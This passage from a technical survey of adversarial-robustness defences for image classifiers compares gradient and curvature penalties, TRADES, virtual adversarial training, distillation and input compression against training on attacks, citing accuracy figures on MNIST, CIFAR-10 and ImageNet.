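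In their MNIST measurements, the penalty cut the average size of the Jacobian from 0.14 to 0.03 on clean digits. On digits altered by DeepFool, the average was 0.055 with the penalty and 0.19 without it. The penalty therefore smoothed the network beyond the clean images too, though by a smaller proportion.

### Label smoothing and logit penalties

Some defences limit the size of the logits instead of their slopes. Label smoothing replaces the target probability of 1 for the correct class with a lower one, such as 0.91, and gives each of the nine other classes 0.01. The loss is then lowest when the correct logit leads the others by ln(0.91/0.01), or about 4.5, whereas in ordinary training a larger lead always lowers the loss. A logit penalty has a similar effect. It adds λ‖z‖², the squared length of the logit vector z, to the loss. Both methods add very little computation because neither needs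 an extra backward pass.

Some of the apparent robustness from these methods comes from gradient masking. Halving all the logits halves both g and K, so every prediction and adversarial example stays the same. For real protection, the slopes have to shrink by a larger factor than the lead, and neither method acts on slopes directly. A network can satisfy either method by keeping its logits steady close to each training image and letting them drop sharply a little further out. A one-step attack then has almost no slope to follow, but an attack with many steps and several random starts may still reach the drop.

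Defensive distillation shows how much the scale of the logits alone can mislead a tester. It divides the logits by a number called the temperature during training and removes the division afterwards. Ross and Doshi-Velez used a temperature of 50. If the largest logit leads the others by 4 after division, it leads them by 200 once the division is removed, which leaves the other classes a probability of about e⁻²⁰⁰. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds that probability to zero, so the computed loss gradient is also zero.

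Ross and Doshi-Velez found that FGSM usually left MNIST and notMNIST images unchanged because the distilled network's gradient vanished, so the network seemed robust. It did no better than an undefended network on adversarial examples made for other models. It also failed when they changed the attack's loss to target a particular wrong class, because the gradient of that loss did not vanish.

AutoAttack, a group of attacks, guards against such mistakes. One of its versions of PGD uses a loss that is a ratio of differences between logits, so rescaling the logits doesn't affect it. Another attack in the group, Square Attack, uses no gradients. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), the paper that introduced AutoAttack, reports that some attacks in the group fail badly on some classifiers, but at least one always works well.

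### Penalising curvature

A small gradient at an image protects it only if the gradient stays small nearby. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) measured the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly its gradient changes, for CIFAR-10 and SVHN networks. They found that the curvature fell sharply after a few rounds of training on adversarial examples.

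They then derived how curvature affects the distance to the nearest adversarial example in a two-class problem. Let c be the rise in loss needed for a mistake, s the length of the input gradient, and ν the largest curvature in any direction. If a quadratic curve describes the loss well, the distance is at least

(s/ν) · ( √(1 + 2νc/s²) − 1 )

If s = 1 and c = 1, the distance is at least 1 with almost no curvature, at least 0.5 with ν = 4, and at least 1/3 with ν = 12. The lower bound shrinks even though the gradient at the image is the same in all three cases.

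A defence has to control both the slope and the curvature of the loss. A straight loss surface with a steep slope is still easy to attack, and curvature lets the loss climb faster than a gentle slope suggests. This is consistent with Goodfellow and colleagues, who blamed adversarial examples on networks being too linear, because their argument was about how the effect of a slope adds up over thousands of pixels.

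The complete table of curvatures for a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 rows and 3,072 columns, so computing it at every training step is impractical. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues instead compared the input gradient at the image with the gradient a short distance away:

loss(x) + γ ‖∇ loss(x + hz) − ∇ loss(x)‖²

Here γ is the weight of the penalty, h sets the distance, and z is a direction of length 1 given by the signs of the gradient. They chose this direction because the loss tends to curve most along it. The penalty, which they called CURE, needs two backward passes per batch, compared with about ten for a strong attack in adversarial training. After ordinary training, they trained the networks with the penalty for 20 more passes through the data.

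On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, a wide residual network trained with CURE kept 41.4% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 45.8% after adversarial training and zero after ordinary training. A smaller residual network kept 36.3% with CURE and 43.7% with adversarial training. To check for gradient masking, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran two more attacks on the wide CURE network. PGD with 100 steps lowered its accuracy only to 41.1%, and an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs alone left it at 44.5%. If the network had been masking its gradients, the second attack should have lowered accuracy more than PGD did.

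PGD with 20 steps was a serious test in 2018, but stronger attacks found more errors. Qin and colleagues attacked a published CURE network by targeting each wrong class in turn and counting an error if any attempt succeeded, which reduced the network's accuracy to 37.6%. CURE does give real protection, but less than it first appeared to.

### Penalising departures from a straight line

CURE checks curvature in one direction at one short distance. Qin and colleagues searched the whole perturbation set for the place where the loss departs most from a straight line. They defined

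γ(ε, x) = max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of | loss(x + δ) − loss(x) − δ·∇ loss(x) |

The last two terms subtract what the gradient at x predicts for the altered image, so γ(ε, x) is the largest error in that prediction within the budget. It follows directly that

| loss(x + δ) − loss(x) | ≤ | δ·∇ loss(x) | + γ(ε, x)

for every allowed δ. If training makes both terms on the right small, no allowed change can raise the loss by much. Their method, local linearity regularisation (LLR), adds weighted versions of both terms to the loss.

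Finding the maximum requires gradient steps like those of PGD, but far fewer. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training with one or two PGD steps produced networks with a jagged loss surface and 0% accuracy under strong attack. LLR reached 44.5% with two steps and only the linearity term. A short search fails to find a high loss on a jagged surface, so jaggedness can lower the loss measured in adversarial training. It does not lower the LLR loss, because LLR penalises jaggedness directly.

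Qin and colleagues compared LLR with their own versions of other defences, using the same wide residual network for each. The figures below are accuracies on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

| Training method | Clean images | 20-step FGSM | Strong PGD, any wrong class | Strong PGD, each wrong class in turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.11% | 56.76% | 53.96% | 48.79% |
| TRADES | 87.40% | 51.63% | 50.46% | 49.48% |
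| CURE | 84.31% | 48.56% | 47.28% | 45.43% |
| LLR | 86.83% | 54.24% | 52.99% | 51.13% |

Adversarial training ranks first under the weakest attack and third under the strongest. LLR loses only about three percentage points between the two, which is consistent with the idea that a simple attack works almost as well as a strong one when the loss surface is nearly linear. CURE does much better here than in its published version. Qin and colleagues replaced ReLU, a common activation function with a sharp corner at zero, with a smooth version called softplus, but they credited most of the improvement in their reimplementations to a better learning-rate schedule.

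On ImageNet with a budget of 4/255, a 152-layer residual network trained with LLR kept 47.0% accuracy under attack, and one trained with adversarial training kept 39.7%. LLR took 7 hours to train instead of 36 on the same 128 processor cores, because it used two gradient steps per batch instead of 30. The ImageNet test covered only 1,000 images and left out the strongest attack, which would have had to loop over 1,000 classes. At a budget of 16/255, both methods kept about 6%, and LLR lost far more accuracy on clean images.

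LLR only partly fits the category of unsupervised defences because it searches the attacker's perturbation set at every training step, although it looks for the least linear point rather than the most harmful one. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) combines the two approaches by adding a similar linearity penalty to adversarial training to prevent catastrophic overfitting.

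### Limiting what each layer can amplify

All the penalties so far depend on measurements at or near training images. *Parseval Networks* (Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2017) instead constrains the weights, which are the same for every input. In ℓ2, the Lipschitz constant of a linear layer is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector. Multiplying the constants of successive layers gives an upper bound for the network. Ten layers with a constant of 2 could stretch a change in the input by a factor of up to 1,024, while ten layers with a constant of 1 cannot lengthen it.

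Their penalty for a weight matrix W is

(β/2) ‖WᵀW − I‖²

where I is the identity matrix and β a weight. It pulls the stretch factors of W towards 1. Minimising it fully at every step would take too long, so Cisse and colleagues made one small correction after each ordinary update:

W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW

Each correction changes a stretch factor s to (1 + β)s − βs³. With β = 0.1, a factor of 1.2 falls to 1.147 and a factor of 0.8 rises to 0.829, so repeated corrections bring both closer to 1. Convolutional layers need an extra rescaling because they use each input number several times. A Parseval network also takes a weighted average of two branches' outputs where an ordinary residual network adds them, because adding the outputs would also add the branches' Lipschitz constants.

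The corrections involve only the weights, so they need no extra pass through the network. For large layers, correcting a random selection of rows is enough. Cisse and colleagues report that their networks trained faster than ordinary ones, matched the best accuracy of the time on clean images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, and were more robust. Adding adversarial examples to the training data made them more robust still. These tests came before Madry and colleagues made PGD the usual attack, so they are weak evidence of how Parseval networks would do today.

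The method doesn't guarantee robustness either, because the single correction keeps the stretch factors only approximately at 1 and the last layer is unconstrained. Reducing the Lipschitz constant K can also shrink the lead g. Some later networks have a proven Lipschitz bound, which can support a certificate.

The same idea extends to curvature. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) shows that the layers' curvature bounds add up to a bound for the whole network when every layer has an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of 1. A designer can then penalise this sum, which applies to all inputs, instead of the curvature at each training image.

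### Can a penalty on clean images match adversarial training?

For years, most researchers thought that gradient penalties were much weaker than adversarial training on large image collections. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, challenged this on ImageNet. They trained a Swin Transformer, a modern image network, on clean images only, with the objective

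0.8 · loss + 1.2 · (ε/σ) · ‖∇ₓ loss‖₁

where ε is 4/255 and σ = 0.225 adjusts for the scaling of pixel values. The ℓ1 norm of the gradient suits an ℓ∞ attacker, who can move every pixel by the full budget. Although training includes no attack examples, the penalty therefore contains the norm and budget of the attack the designer expects.

They tested the network with AutoAttack and compared it with a network trained adversarially using three PGD steps. Both networks started from the same kind of pretrained model.

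| Training method | Clean images | AutoAttack, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 | Time per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.75 s |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% | 1.85 s |
| Adversarial training | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% | 2.94 s |

At the usual perturbation budget of 4/255, the penalty achieved 92% of adversarial training's robust accuracy in 63% of the computing time. Raising the penalty's weight from 1.2 to 1.4 increased robust accuracy to 52.48% but lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points. Under 100-step PGD at budgets up to 32/255, the penalised network's accuracy stayed within ten percentage points of the adversarially trained network's.

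The penalty's effect depends heavily on the activation function. A ReLU unit outputs zero for negative inputs and the input itself for positive ones, so its slope jumps at zero. When training adjusts the weights to shrink the input gradient, units switch on or off and the gradient jumps in ways that its derivative doesn't predict. Smooth functions such as GeLU and SiLU avoid these jumps, and Swin Transformers already use smooth activations.

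Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested this explanation by training the same 50-layer residual network with each function. The figures are accuracies under AutoAttack at 4/255.

| Training method | ReLU | GeLU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | 6.82% | 30.00% | 30.58% |
| Adversarial training | 31.60% | 32.64% | 33.40% |

With ReLU, the gradient penalty also reduced clean accuracy to 16.94%. Switching to GeLU raised robust accuracy by about 23 percentage points with the penalty, but by only one with adversarial training. This difference is good evidence that earlier penalties failed partly because of the networks researchers used. Training also collapsed, even in smooth networks, if the early learning rate was too high or the optimiser did not adapt its step sizes. Smooth activation functions can also help adversarial training. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in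 Adversarial Training* (2021) found that activation functions with low curvature largely prevent robust overfitting, in which a network becomes more robust on its training images than on new ones.

A penalty on gradients might cause gradient masking, so Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues checked for it in several ways. Doubling the number of steps in the gradient-based parts of AutoAttack increased its success rate by only 0.02 percentage points, and adding further attacks increased it by 0.08. Examples made for the adversarially trained network were less effective against the penalised network than examples made for the penalised network itself, as expected if its gradients are informative. Accuracy also fell smoothly to zero as the perturbation budget grew. These checks make large-scale masking unlikely, although an attack designed for this penalty might still lower the network's robust accuracy.

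The remaining gap to adversarial training seems to come from how the loss behaves around the images. The two robust networks had almost identical average gradients and curvatures on clean images, but these measures rose faster in the penalised network along the direction of an attack. Its loss also departed from a straight line by more than twice as much, on average, as the adversarially trained network's under random changes within the budget. The penalty at clean images therefore smoothed much of the surrounding region, but less evenly than adversarial training did.

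In another experiment, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues applied the gradient penalty at adversarial images, and robust accuracy rose to 56.49%, slightly above that of adversarial training. But they started from the adversarially trained network and continued for only one pass through the data, so the penalty contributed little of that accuracy.

On CIFAR-10, a small residual network trained with the penalty had 39.60% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 42.05% for adversarial training, and was eight percentage points more accurate on clean images. Madry and colleagues' original network scored higher than both under attack, at 44.04%, which suggests that adversarial training could have done better in this comparison. The ImageNet comparison used a medium-sized Swin Transformer, and a larger version with adversarial training had already reached 59.56%. It is not known whether the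 penalty would match adversarial training in larger networks, or with the hundreds of millions of synthetic images used to reach the best CIFAR-10 scores. The ImageNet result also comes from a single research group.

Robustness also depends on properties of the gradient other than its size. In a further experiment, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a network to align the gradients of its logits with the edges in each image, without penalising their size. The network had 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, about 60% of what adversarial training achieved. They suggest that an architecture built to rely on edges might be partly robust after ordinary training, without a penalty or adversarial examples.

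## When do training on attacks and smoothing amount to the same thing?

Training on attacks and penalising the input gradient have almost the same effect when the attacker's budget is small enough that the loss is nearly linear around each image. With a larger budget, the loss can curve within the attacker's range, and penalising the gradient only at the clean images may miss harmful changes that an attacker would find. Some defences belong to both classes because they search for a harmful change and then use it to smooth the model.

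### From the worst loss to a penalty

Let g be the input gradient at an image x. For a small change δ,

loss(x + δ) ≈ loss(x) + δ·g

where δ·g multiplies each pixel's change by its slope and adds up the results. With an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the FGSM change raises this estimate the most. Each pixel then adds ε times the absolute value of its slope, so the total rise is ε times the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. For other norms,

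max over ‖δ‖p ≤ ε of loss(x + δ) ≈ loss(x) + ε‖g‖q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

The ℓq norm is the dual of the ℓp norm. Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, derived this general form and worked out three cases:

- An ℓ∞ attacker moves every pixel by the full budget, which corresponds to a penalty on the ℓ1 norm of the gradient.
- An ℓ2 attacker moves the image straight along the gradient, which corresponds to a penalty on its ℓ2 norm.
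- An ℓ1 attacker spends the whole budget on the pixel with the steepest slope, which corresponds to a penalty on the ℓ∞ norm.

The choice of norm for the gradient penalty therefore also determines the attack, and the penalty's weight acts as the limit on the size of the perturbation. Ross and Doshi-Velez penalised the ℓ2 norm of the gradient, which matches an ℓ2 attack, but they tested their networks with FGSM, an ℓ∞ attack.

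A logistic classifier with three inputs shows how good the approximation is. Its weights are (2, −1, 0.5), the input is (0.4, 0.1, 0.2) and the correct label is positive. The margin, which is the weighted sum of the inputs, is 0.8 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.8. The loss is ln(1 + exp(−margin)), or 0.371. An attacker with a budget of 0.1 can do the following damage:

| Attacker's norm | Dual norm | Weights measured in the dual norm | Margin after the attack | True loss | First-order estimate |
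|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | 3.5 | 0.45 | 0.493 | 0.480 |
| ℓ2 | ℓ2 | 2.29 | 0.57 | 0.448 | 0.442 |
| ℓ1 | ℓ∞ | 2 | 0.60 | 0.437 | 0.433 |

In the ℓ∞ case, the attacker lowers the first and third inputs by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.1, which cuts the margin by 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.35. The estimate is slightly low in every row because the loss gets steeper as the margin shrinks.

With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, the margin falls to −0.95 and the classifier gets the answer wrong. The true loss is 1.277, but the estimate is 0.914. The estimate is too low because it uses the loss's rate of increase at the original input, 0.31 per unit of lost margin, throughout, although the rate rises to 0.72 at the attacked input.

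The approximation can be much worse for a confident classifier. If every weight is ten times larger, the decision boundary stays in the same place, but the margin is 8 and the loss is almost flat at the original input. The estimate for a budget of 0.5 is then 0.006, while the true loss is 9.5. In a deep network, the margin is also a nonlinear function of the input, which adds further error.

### Does the link hold in trained networks?

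*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) applies the same reasoning to the training used by Goodfellow and colleagues, which averages the loss on clean and attacked images. To first order, this average equals the ordinary loss plus a gradient penalty with weight ε/2.

They tested the result by training convolutional networks with the same architecture on CIFAR-10. Some were trained with a penalty on the ℓ1 or ℓ2 norm of the gradient, some on the matching one-step attacks, and some on seven-step PGD. Across a range of strengths, each penalty gave nearly the same average gradient, accuracy and vulnerability as its matching attack. PGD training gave no better trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability than the simpler methods.

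The attacks in this test changed each pixel by at most 0.5% of its range. The standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is about 3.1%, six times larger, so the experiment confirmed the link only for small perturbations, where it was most likely to hold. At a budget of 4/255 on ImageNet, the gradient penalty of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues did slightly worse than adversarial training.

The choice of norm also mattered less than the derivation suggests. After Simon-Gabriel and colleagues rescaled the budgets for the number of pixels, penalties on the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms gave almost identical results. The two norms rose and fell together across networks, so reducing one also reduced the other. The result covers only these two norms and very small perturbations.

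The dual norm also corrects Goodfellow and colleagues' prediction that an attack's effect grows in proportion to the number of inputs. Their prediction assumed a fixed average weight, but designers usually initialise networks with smaller weights when there are more inputs. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues showed that the ℓ1 norm of the gradient then grows with the square root of the number of inputs. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to as many as 256 pixels per side, which multiplies the number of inputs by 64 and should multiply the norm by eight. The norm grew as predicted after ordinary training, but strong enough PGD training removed its dependence on the number of inputs.

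A first-order argument does little to explain why attacks with many steps do more damage. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) addresses this using the Jacobian of the logits, the matrix of their slopes with respect to the input. The Jacobian's operator norm is the largest change in the logits, calculated from these slopes, for an input change of size 1. Finding it requires a search because the worst direction depends on all the logits together.

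For ℓ2 changes, the standard search is the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a direction by the Jacobian and then by its transpose. Suppose the first of two inputs changes the first logit at a rate of 3, and the second input changes the second logit at a rate of 1. Starting from the direction (1, 1), one round gives (9, 1) and two rounds give (81, 1), so the direction soon lies almost entirely along the more sensitive input. A step of PGD does something similar, with a forward pass in place of the first multiplication and a backward pass in place of the second.

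Roth and colleagues proved that PGD training is equivalent to penalising the operator norm under three conditions:

- The attack maximises the distance between the clean and attacked logits instead of the usual cross-entropy loss.
- All allowed changes stay within a region where the network is exactly linear. A ReLU network consists of many such regions.
- The step size of the attack is unlimited, so that each step depends only on the latest gradient and not on the previous position.

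Practical adversarial training meets none of these conditions exactly. The linearity condition matters most, and Roth and colleagues checked it on CIFAR-10. Adversarially trained networks stayed close to linear for perturbations up to the maximum size used in training, but ordinary networks did not. Successful adversarial training therefore helps create the conditions under which it resembles a penalty.

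They also compared the two methods directly on a small convolutional network and a wide residual network. When they tuned the penalty to match the clean accuracy of adversarial training, the two methods were equally robust to a 10-step attack over a range of budgets. Penalizing the weights of each layer separately gave little protection. Such a penalty limits the network's slope everywhere, including regions that contain no images, so much of its effect can be wasted.

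This is better evidence than the first-order test, because the budget was large enough to fool an ordinary network on almost every image. But it was the smallest budget that did so. A 10-step attack is also weak by current standards, although Roth and colleagues report that more steps did not change their conclusions. The penalty doesn't save time over PGD, because its search takes as much computation.

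They also used the theory to explain why gradient penalties and FGSM training often fail against multi-step attacks. A single gradient does not always point in the direction that changes the logits most. This may be part of the reason, but using ReLU also accounts for some of the earlier penalties' failures.

### Virtual adversarial training

Virtual adversarial training looks for the small change that most alters the model's prediction, whatever the correct label is. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015) introduced it in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, as a way to learn from unlabelled data as well as labelled data. The full objective, from Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, is

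loss on labelled images + α · average over all images of D( p(x), p(x + r) )

Here p(x) is the list of class probabilities the model gives for x. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one list of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are identical. The change r is the one of ℓ2 length at most ε that makes D largest. If the model gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for the clean image and 0.6 and 0.4 for the altered one, D is about 0.23.

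The search can't begin by following the gradient at the clean image. With no change to the image, D is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero. Miyato and colleagues instead use the curvature of D, which they estimate as follows:

1. Choose a random direction for each image.
2. Move the image a tiny distance (10⁻⁶) in that direction and compute the gradient of D there.
3. Stretch or shrink this gradient to length ε, and use it as r.
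4. Update the weights to lower the loss on the labelled images and the divergence between p(x) and p(x + r), treating p(x) as a fixed target.

Step 2 works because the gradient a tiny distance away reflects the curvature in every direction, weighted towards the most sharply curved. Repeating the step is another case of the power method, but Miyato and colleagues found that one round was enough. Each update then needs three backward passes, about three times the computation of ordinary training.

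On MNIST, the method reduced the error rate on clean test digits from 1.11% to 0.64%, compared with 0.71% for one-step adversarial training in ℓ2 and 0.84% for random changes. With only 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, its error rate was 14.87%, compared with 18.56% for random changes. These results show that searching for a bad direction improves ordinary accuracy more than choosing one at random, but they don't measure resistance to attack.

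The method has an unsupervised goal, which is to make the model smooth, but every update uses an image that the method has altered to change the model's prediction.

### TRADES

TRADES uses a similar smoothness term but searches for the harmful change with PGD. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) starts by writing the robust error, the rate at which a model fails under attack, as the sum of two rates. The first is how often the model misclassifies the clean image. The second is how often it classifies the clean image correctly but a decision boundary lies within the attacker's reach.

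Reducing one of these errors can increase the other. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which inputs are numbers between 0 and 1 and the correct class alternates between intervals of length ε. A classifier that makes no mistakes on clean inputs has a robust error of 100%, because an attacker who can change an input by up to ε can move any input into a neighbouring interval. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, with or without an attack.

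TRADES has one term for each kind of error:

L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ within ε of x of L(f(x), f(x′))

L is the cross-entropy loss, f(x) the model's predicted probabilities and y the correct label. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second term penalises any difference between the predictions for the clean and attacked images, which pushes the decision boundary away from the data. As in virtual adversarial training, the search for x′ doesn't use the label. The gradient for this search is also zero at the clean image, so Zhang and colleagues add a little random noise before starting PGD.

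The weight 1/λ controls the trade-off. Zhang and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, roughly 8/255, and attacked it with 20-step PGD. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy from 26.5% to 50.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%.

With a wide residual network and a weight of 6, TRADES kept 56.6% accuracy under this attack, compared with 47.0% for the network of Madry and colleagues. Its clean accuracy was lower, at 84.9% versus 87.3%. Qin and colleagues later found the two defences almost equally accurate under the strongest attack.

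Zhang and colleagues classed TRADES as regularisation, which means adding a penalty to the loss, and adversarial training as robust optimisation. But TRADES counts as a supervised defence here because it runs PGD at every training step, so its training includes inputs that imitate an attack. It is also very close to virtual adversarial training. Helland and VanHoudnos (2021), in *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers*, note that the published TRADES code uses the KL divergence in its search. They show that with this choice, and for an ℓ2 attacker with a small budget, the smoothness term penalises the same curvature as virtual adversarial training.

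The smoothness term in TRADES needs no labels, so TRADES can also use unlabelled images. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) does this by comparing the new model's predictions on attacked unlabelled images with an ordinary model's predictions on the clean versions.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a network with Ross and Doshi-Velez's gradient penalty, and its accuracy under PGD was 0%. This is little evidence against the link between training on attacks and penalising gradients, because the penalty was probably too weak to change the network much, and a stronger one might behave differently. The network's clean accuracy was 95.34%, almost the same as the 95.29% of an undefended network, whereas effective defences usually reduce clean accuracy by several points.

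### Orientation and smoothness

Smoothness alone is not enough, because a model that gives every image the same answer is perfectly smooth but cannot tell classes apart. Helland and VanHoudnos therefore distinguish two parts of the training objective. The ordinary loss places the decision boundary between the classes, and the additional term makes the model's output change slowly near the data. To first order, adversarial training contains both parts, and TRADES writes them as separate terms.

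Helland and VanHoudnos examined the two parts, orientation and smoothness, by training 18-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 with different methods. FGSM, PGD and TRADES training generate attacks and combine both parts. Two penalties, one on the input gradient and one on a weighted version of the Jacobian, approximate this combination without searching for attacks. Defensive distillation smooths the model without adversarial training, and ordinary training adds no special smoothing. The researchers also trained a TRADES network with a weight of 10,000 on the smoothness term, so the other term contributed little.

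They first measured accuracy under 50-step PGD with up to ten restarts, at ℓ∞ budgets from 0 to 50/255. TRADES was the most robust, closely followed by PGD and FGSM training. The networks trained with the two penalties came next and had the lowest accuracy on clean images. The accuracy of the ordinary and distilled networks quickly fell to zero. Residual networks of this kind normally use ReLU, so the activation function may explain part of the penalties' poor results.

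Helland and VanHoudnos then started from random noise and changed it over 2,048 steps, with no limit on the size of the change, until each network assigned it to a chosen class. For the ordinary network, the result still looked mostly like noise. The distilled network produced more visible patterns, but the class was usually unrecognisable. The penalised networks produced recognisable parts, such as tyres, antlers and masts, and the networks trained on FGSM and PGD produced the clearest pictures. The TRADES network with the weight of 10,000 classified every image as a ship, so no attack could change its answer, but it was useless as a classifier.

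The results suggest that smoothness helps only when the boundary also follows the differences between the classes. However, the experiments do not fully separate these two properties. The distilled network learned from another network's predictions and so inherited some of its orientation, and the always-ship network is too extreme to show what moderate smoothing alone would do. Helland and VanHoudnos also judged the pictures by eye. The most robust network, trained with TRADES at the usual weight, produced less recognisable pictures than the networks trained on FGSM or PGD did, so recognisability is not a reliable measure of robustness.

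### What remains of the distinction

The methods still differ in how far from the training data they check the model and in whether they use the correct label to choose the direction of the perturbation.

| Method | Where training checks the model | Is the direction based on the label? |
|---|---|---|
| Input-gradient penalty | At the clean image | Yes |
| Operator-norm penalty | At the clean image, after a search for the most sensitive direction | No |
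| CURE | At the clean image and a short distance away | Yes |
| Virtual adversarial training | At the clean image and one point a distance ε away | No |
| FGSM training | At one point on the edge of the budget | Yes |
| TRADES | At the clean image and the end of a search within the budget | No |
| PGD training | At the end of a search within the budget | Yes |

Checking further out matters when the loss bends within the budget, as it did in the penalised network of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues.

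No method in the table checks the model far from the training images. Roth and colleagues measured how large a random change must be to switch many of a network's ReLU units on or off. Adversarial training and the operator-norm penalty both made the network more stable around test images, but neither had any effect around images of pure noise. Even test images may get less protection than training images. In Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' networks, the average gradient shrank on the training images during training but grew on the test images.

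Whether training generates attack samples is a less reliable criterion, because it can depend on how a programmer computes the penalty. Lowering a gradient penalty requires second derivatives, which Ross and Doshi-Velez computed with a second backward pass. Ororbia, Kifer and Giles (2016), in *Unifying Adversarial Training Algorithms with Flexible Deep Data Gradient Regularization*, estimated them by comparing derivatives of the loss at the clean image and at an altered one. For a penalty on the ℓ1 norm, the altered image is

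x̂ = x + φ · sign(g)

which is an FGSM example with budget φ. If the penalty has weight λ, each update follows

(1 − λ/φ) · ∇loss(x) + (λ/φ) · ∇loss(x̂)

where ∇ now means the derivative with respect to the weights. Setting λ to φ/2 gives equal weight to the clean and altered images, which is the training rule of Goodfellow and colleagues. Setting λ to φ leaves only the altered image.

The same penalty therefore counts as unsupervised when calculated one way and supervised when calculated the other. If φ is tiny, x̂ only serves to estimate a derivative and will rarely fool the model. At φ = 8/255 the estimate may be poor, but x̂ is an adversarial example at the standard budget, so training uses the kind of input an attacker would try.

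## Does removing nuisance variables stop attacks?

If an attack relies on variation that is irrelevant to the correct answer, a designer could block it by discarding that variation. Researchers have tried this by training on softer labels, coarsening the image, limiting how much information passes through the network, and cleaning the image with a model of normal data. A related approach rejects inputs that look abnormal instead of altering them. Most of these defences did well in their first tests but much worse against attacks designed to defeat them.

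### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation relies on the softmax function, which turns logits z into class probabilities. With a temperature T, the probability of class i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Suppose a network gives an image of a handwritten 7 the logits 10 for "7", 6 for "1" and 2 for "4". At T = 1 the probabilities are 0.982, 0.018 and 0.0003. At T = 20 they are 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27. The order is the same, but the softer probabilities show much more clearly that this 7 looks more like a 1 than a 4.

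Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, trained one network at a high temperature and then trained a second to reproduce its probabilities. They hoped the second network would learn how the classes resemble each other instead of memorising incidental details of the training images. On one of their networks, the success rate of the attack they tested fell from 95% to below 0.5%.

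Defensive distillation protected networks by masking gradients, since the gradient of the loss vanishes once the temperature is removed. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, attacked the logits directly and succeeded every time, on both distilled and undistilled networks.

Distillation is also a poor example of removing nuisance variables. It began as a way to compress a large network into a small one, but the defence uses two networks of the same size, and the second still receives every pixel.

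### Compressing the input

Feature squeezing discards part of the input by reducing the number of colour levels or blurring the image. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, rejected inputs whose predictions changed a lot after squeezing, and reported high detection rates against the attacks of the time.

Rounding removes some small changes and enlarges others. With eight levels between 0 and 1, the levels are 0.143 apart. A pixel that an attacker moves from 0.44 to 0.47 rounds to 0.429 both times, so the change disappears. A pixel that moves from 0.49 to 0.52 jumps from 0.429 to 0.571, nearly five times the original change. An attacker who knows about the rounding can look for pixels near a threshold. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked feature squeezing with full knowledge of it and found adversarial examples with little distortion. Squeezing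 can also harm clean images because reducing the colour depth may remove useful features, as *Towards Defending against Adversarial Examples via Attack-Invariant Features* notes.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a set of images varies most, and a designer can keep those and drop the rest. But PCA ranks directions by how much the images vary along them, not by how well they separate the classes. An attacker can also confine the perturbation to the directions that remain. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detectors, several of them based on PCA. One had apparently worked because the border pixels of MNIST digits are almost always black, so any change there stood out. Its success was therefore little evidence about adversarial examples in general.

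It is difficult to choose how much to compress an image, because a compressor that reproduces fine detail also reproduces the perturbation. In *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation*, Lin, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) compressed CIFAR-10 images with methods that store each image as a product of smaller arrays, then rebuilt the images and passed them to an ordinary classifier. With the most faithful method, accuracy was 94.3% on clean images, almost the same as without compression, but only 1.0% under AutoAttack. With a coarser method, accuracy was 84.6% on clean images and 51.6% under attack.

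### Information bottleneck training

Information bottleneck training lets the network learn what to discard. The network turns the input X into an internal code Z, from which it predicts the label Y. The objective is to maximise

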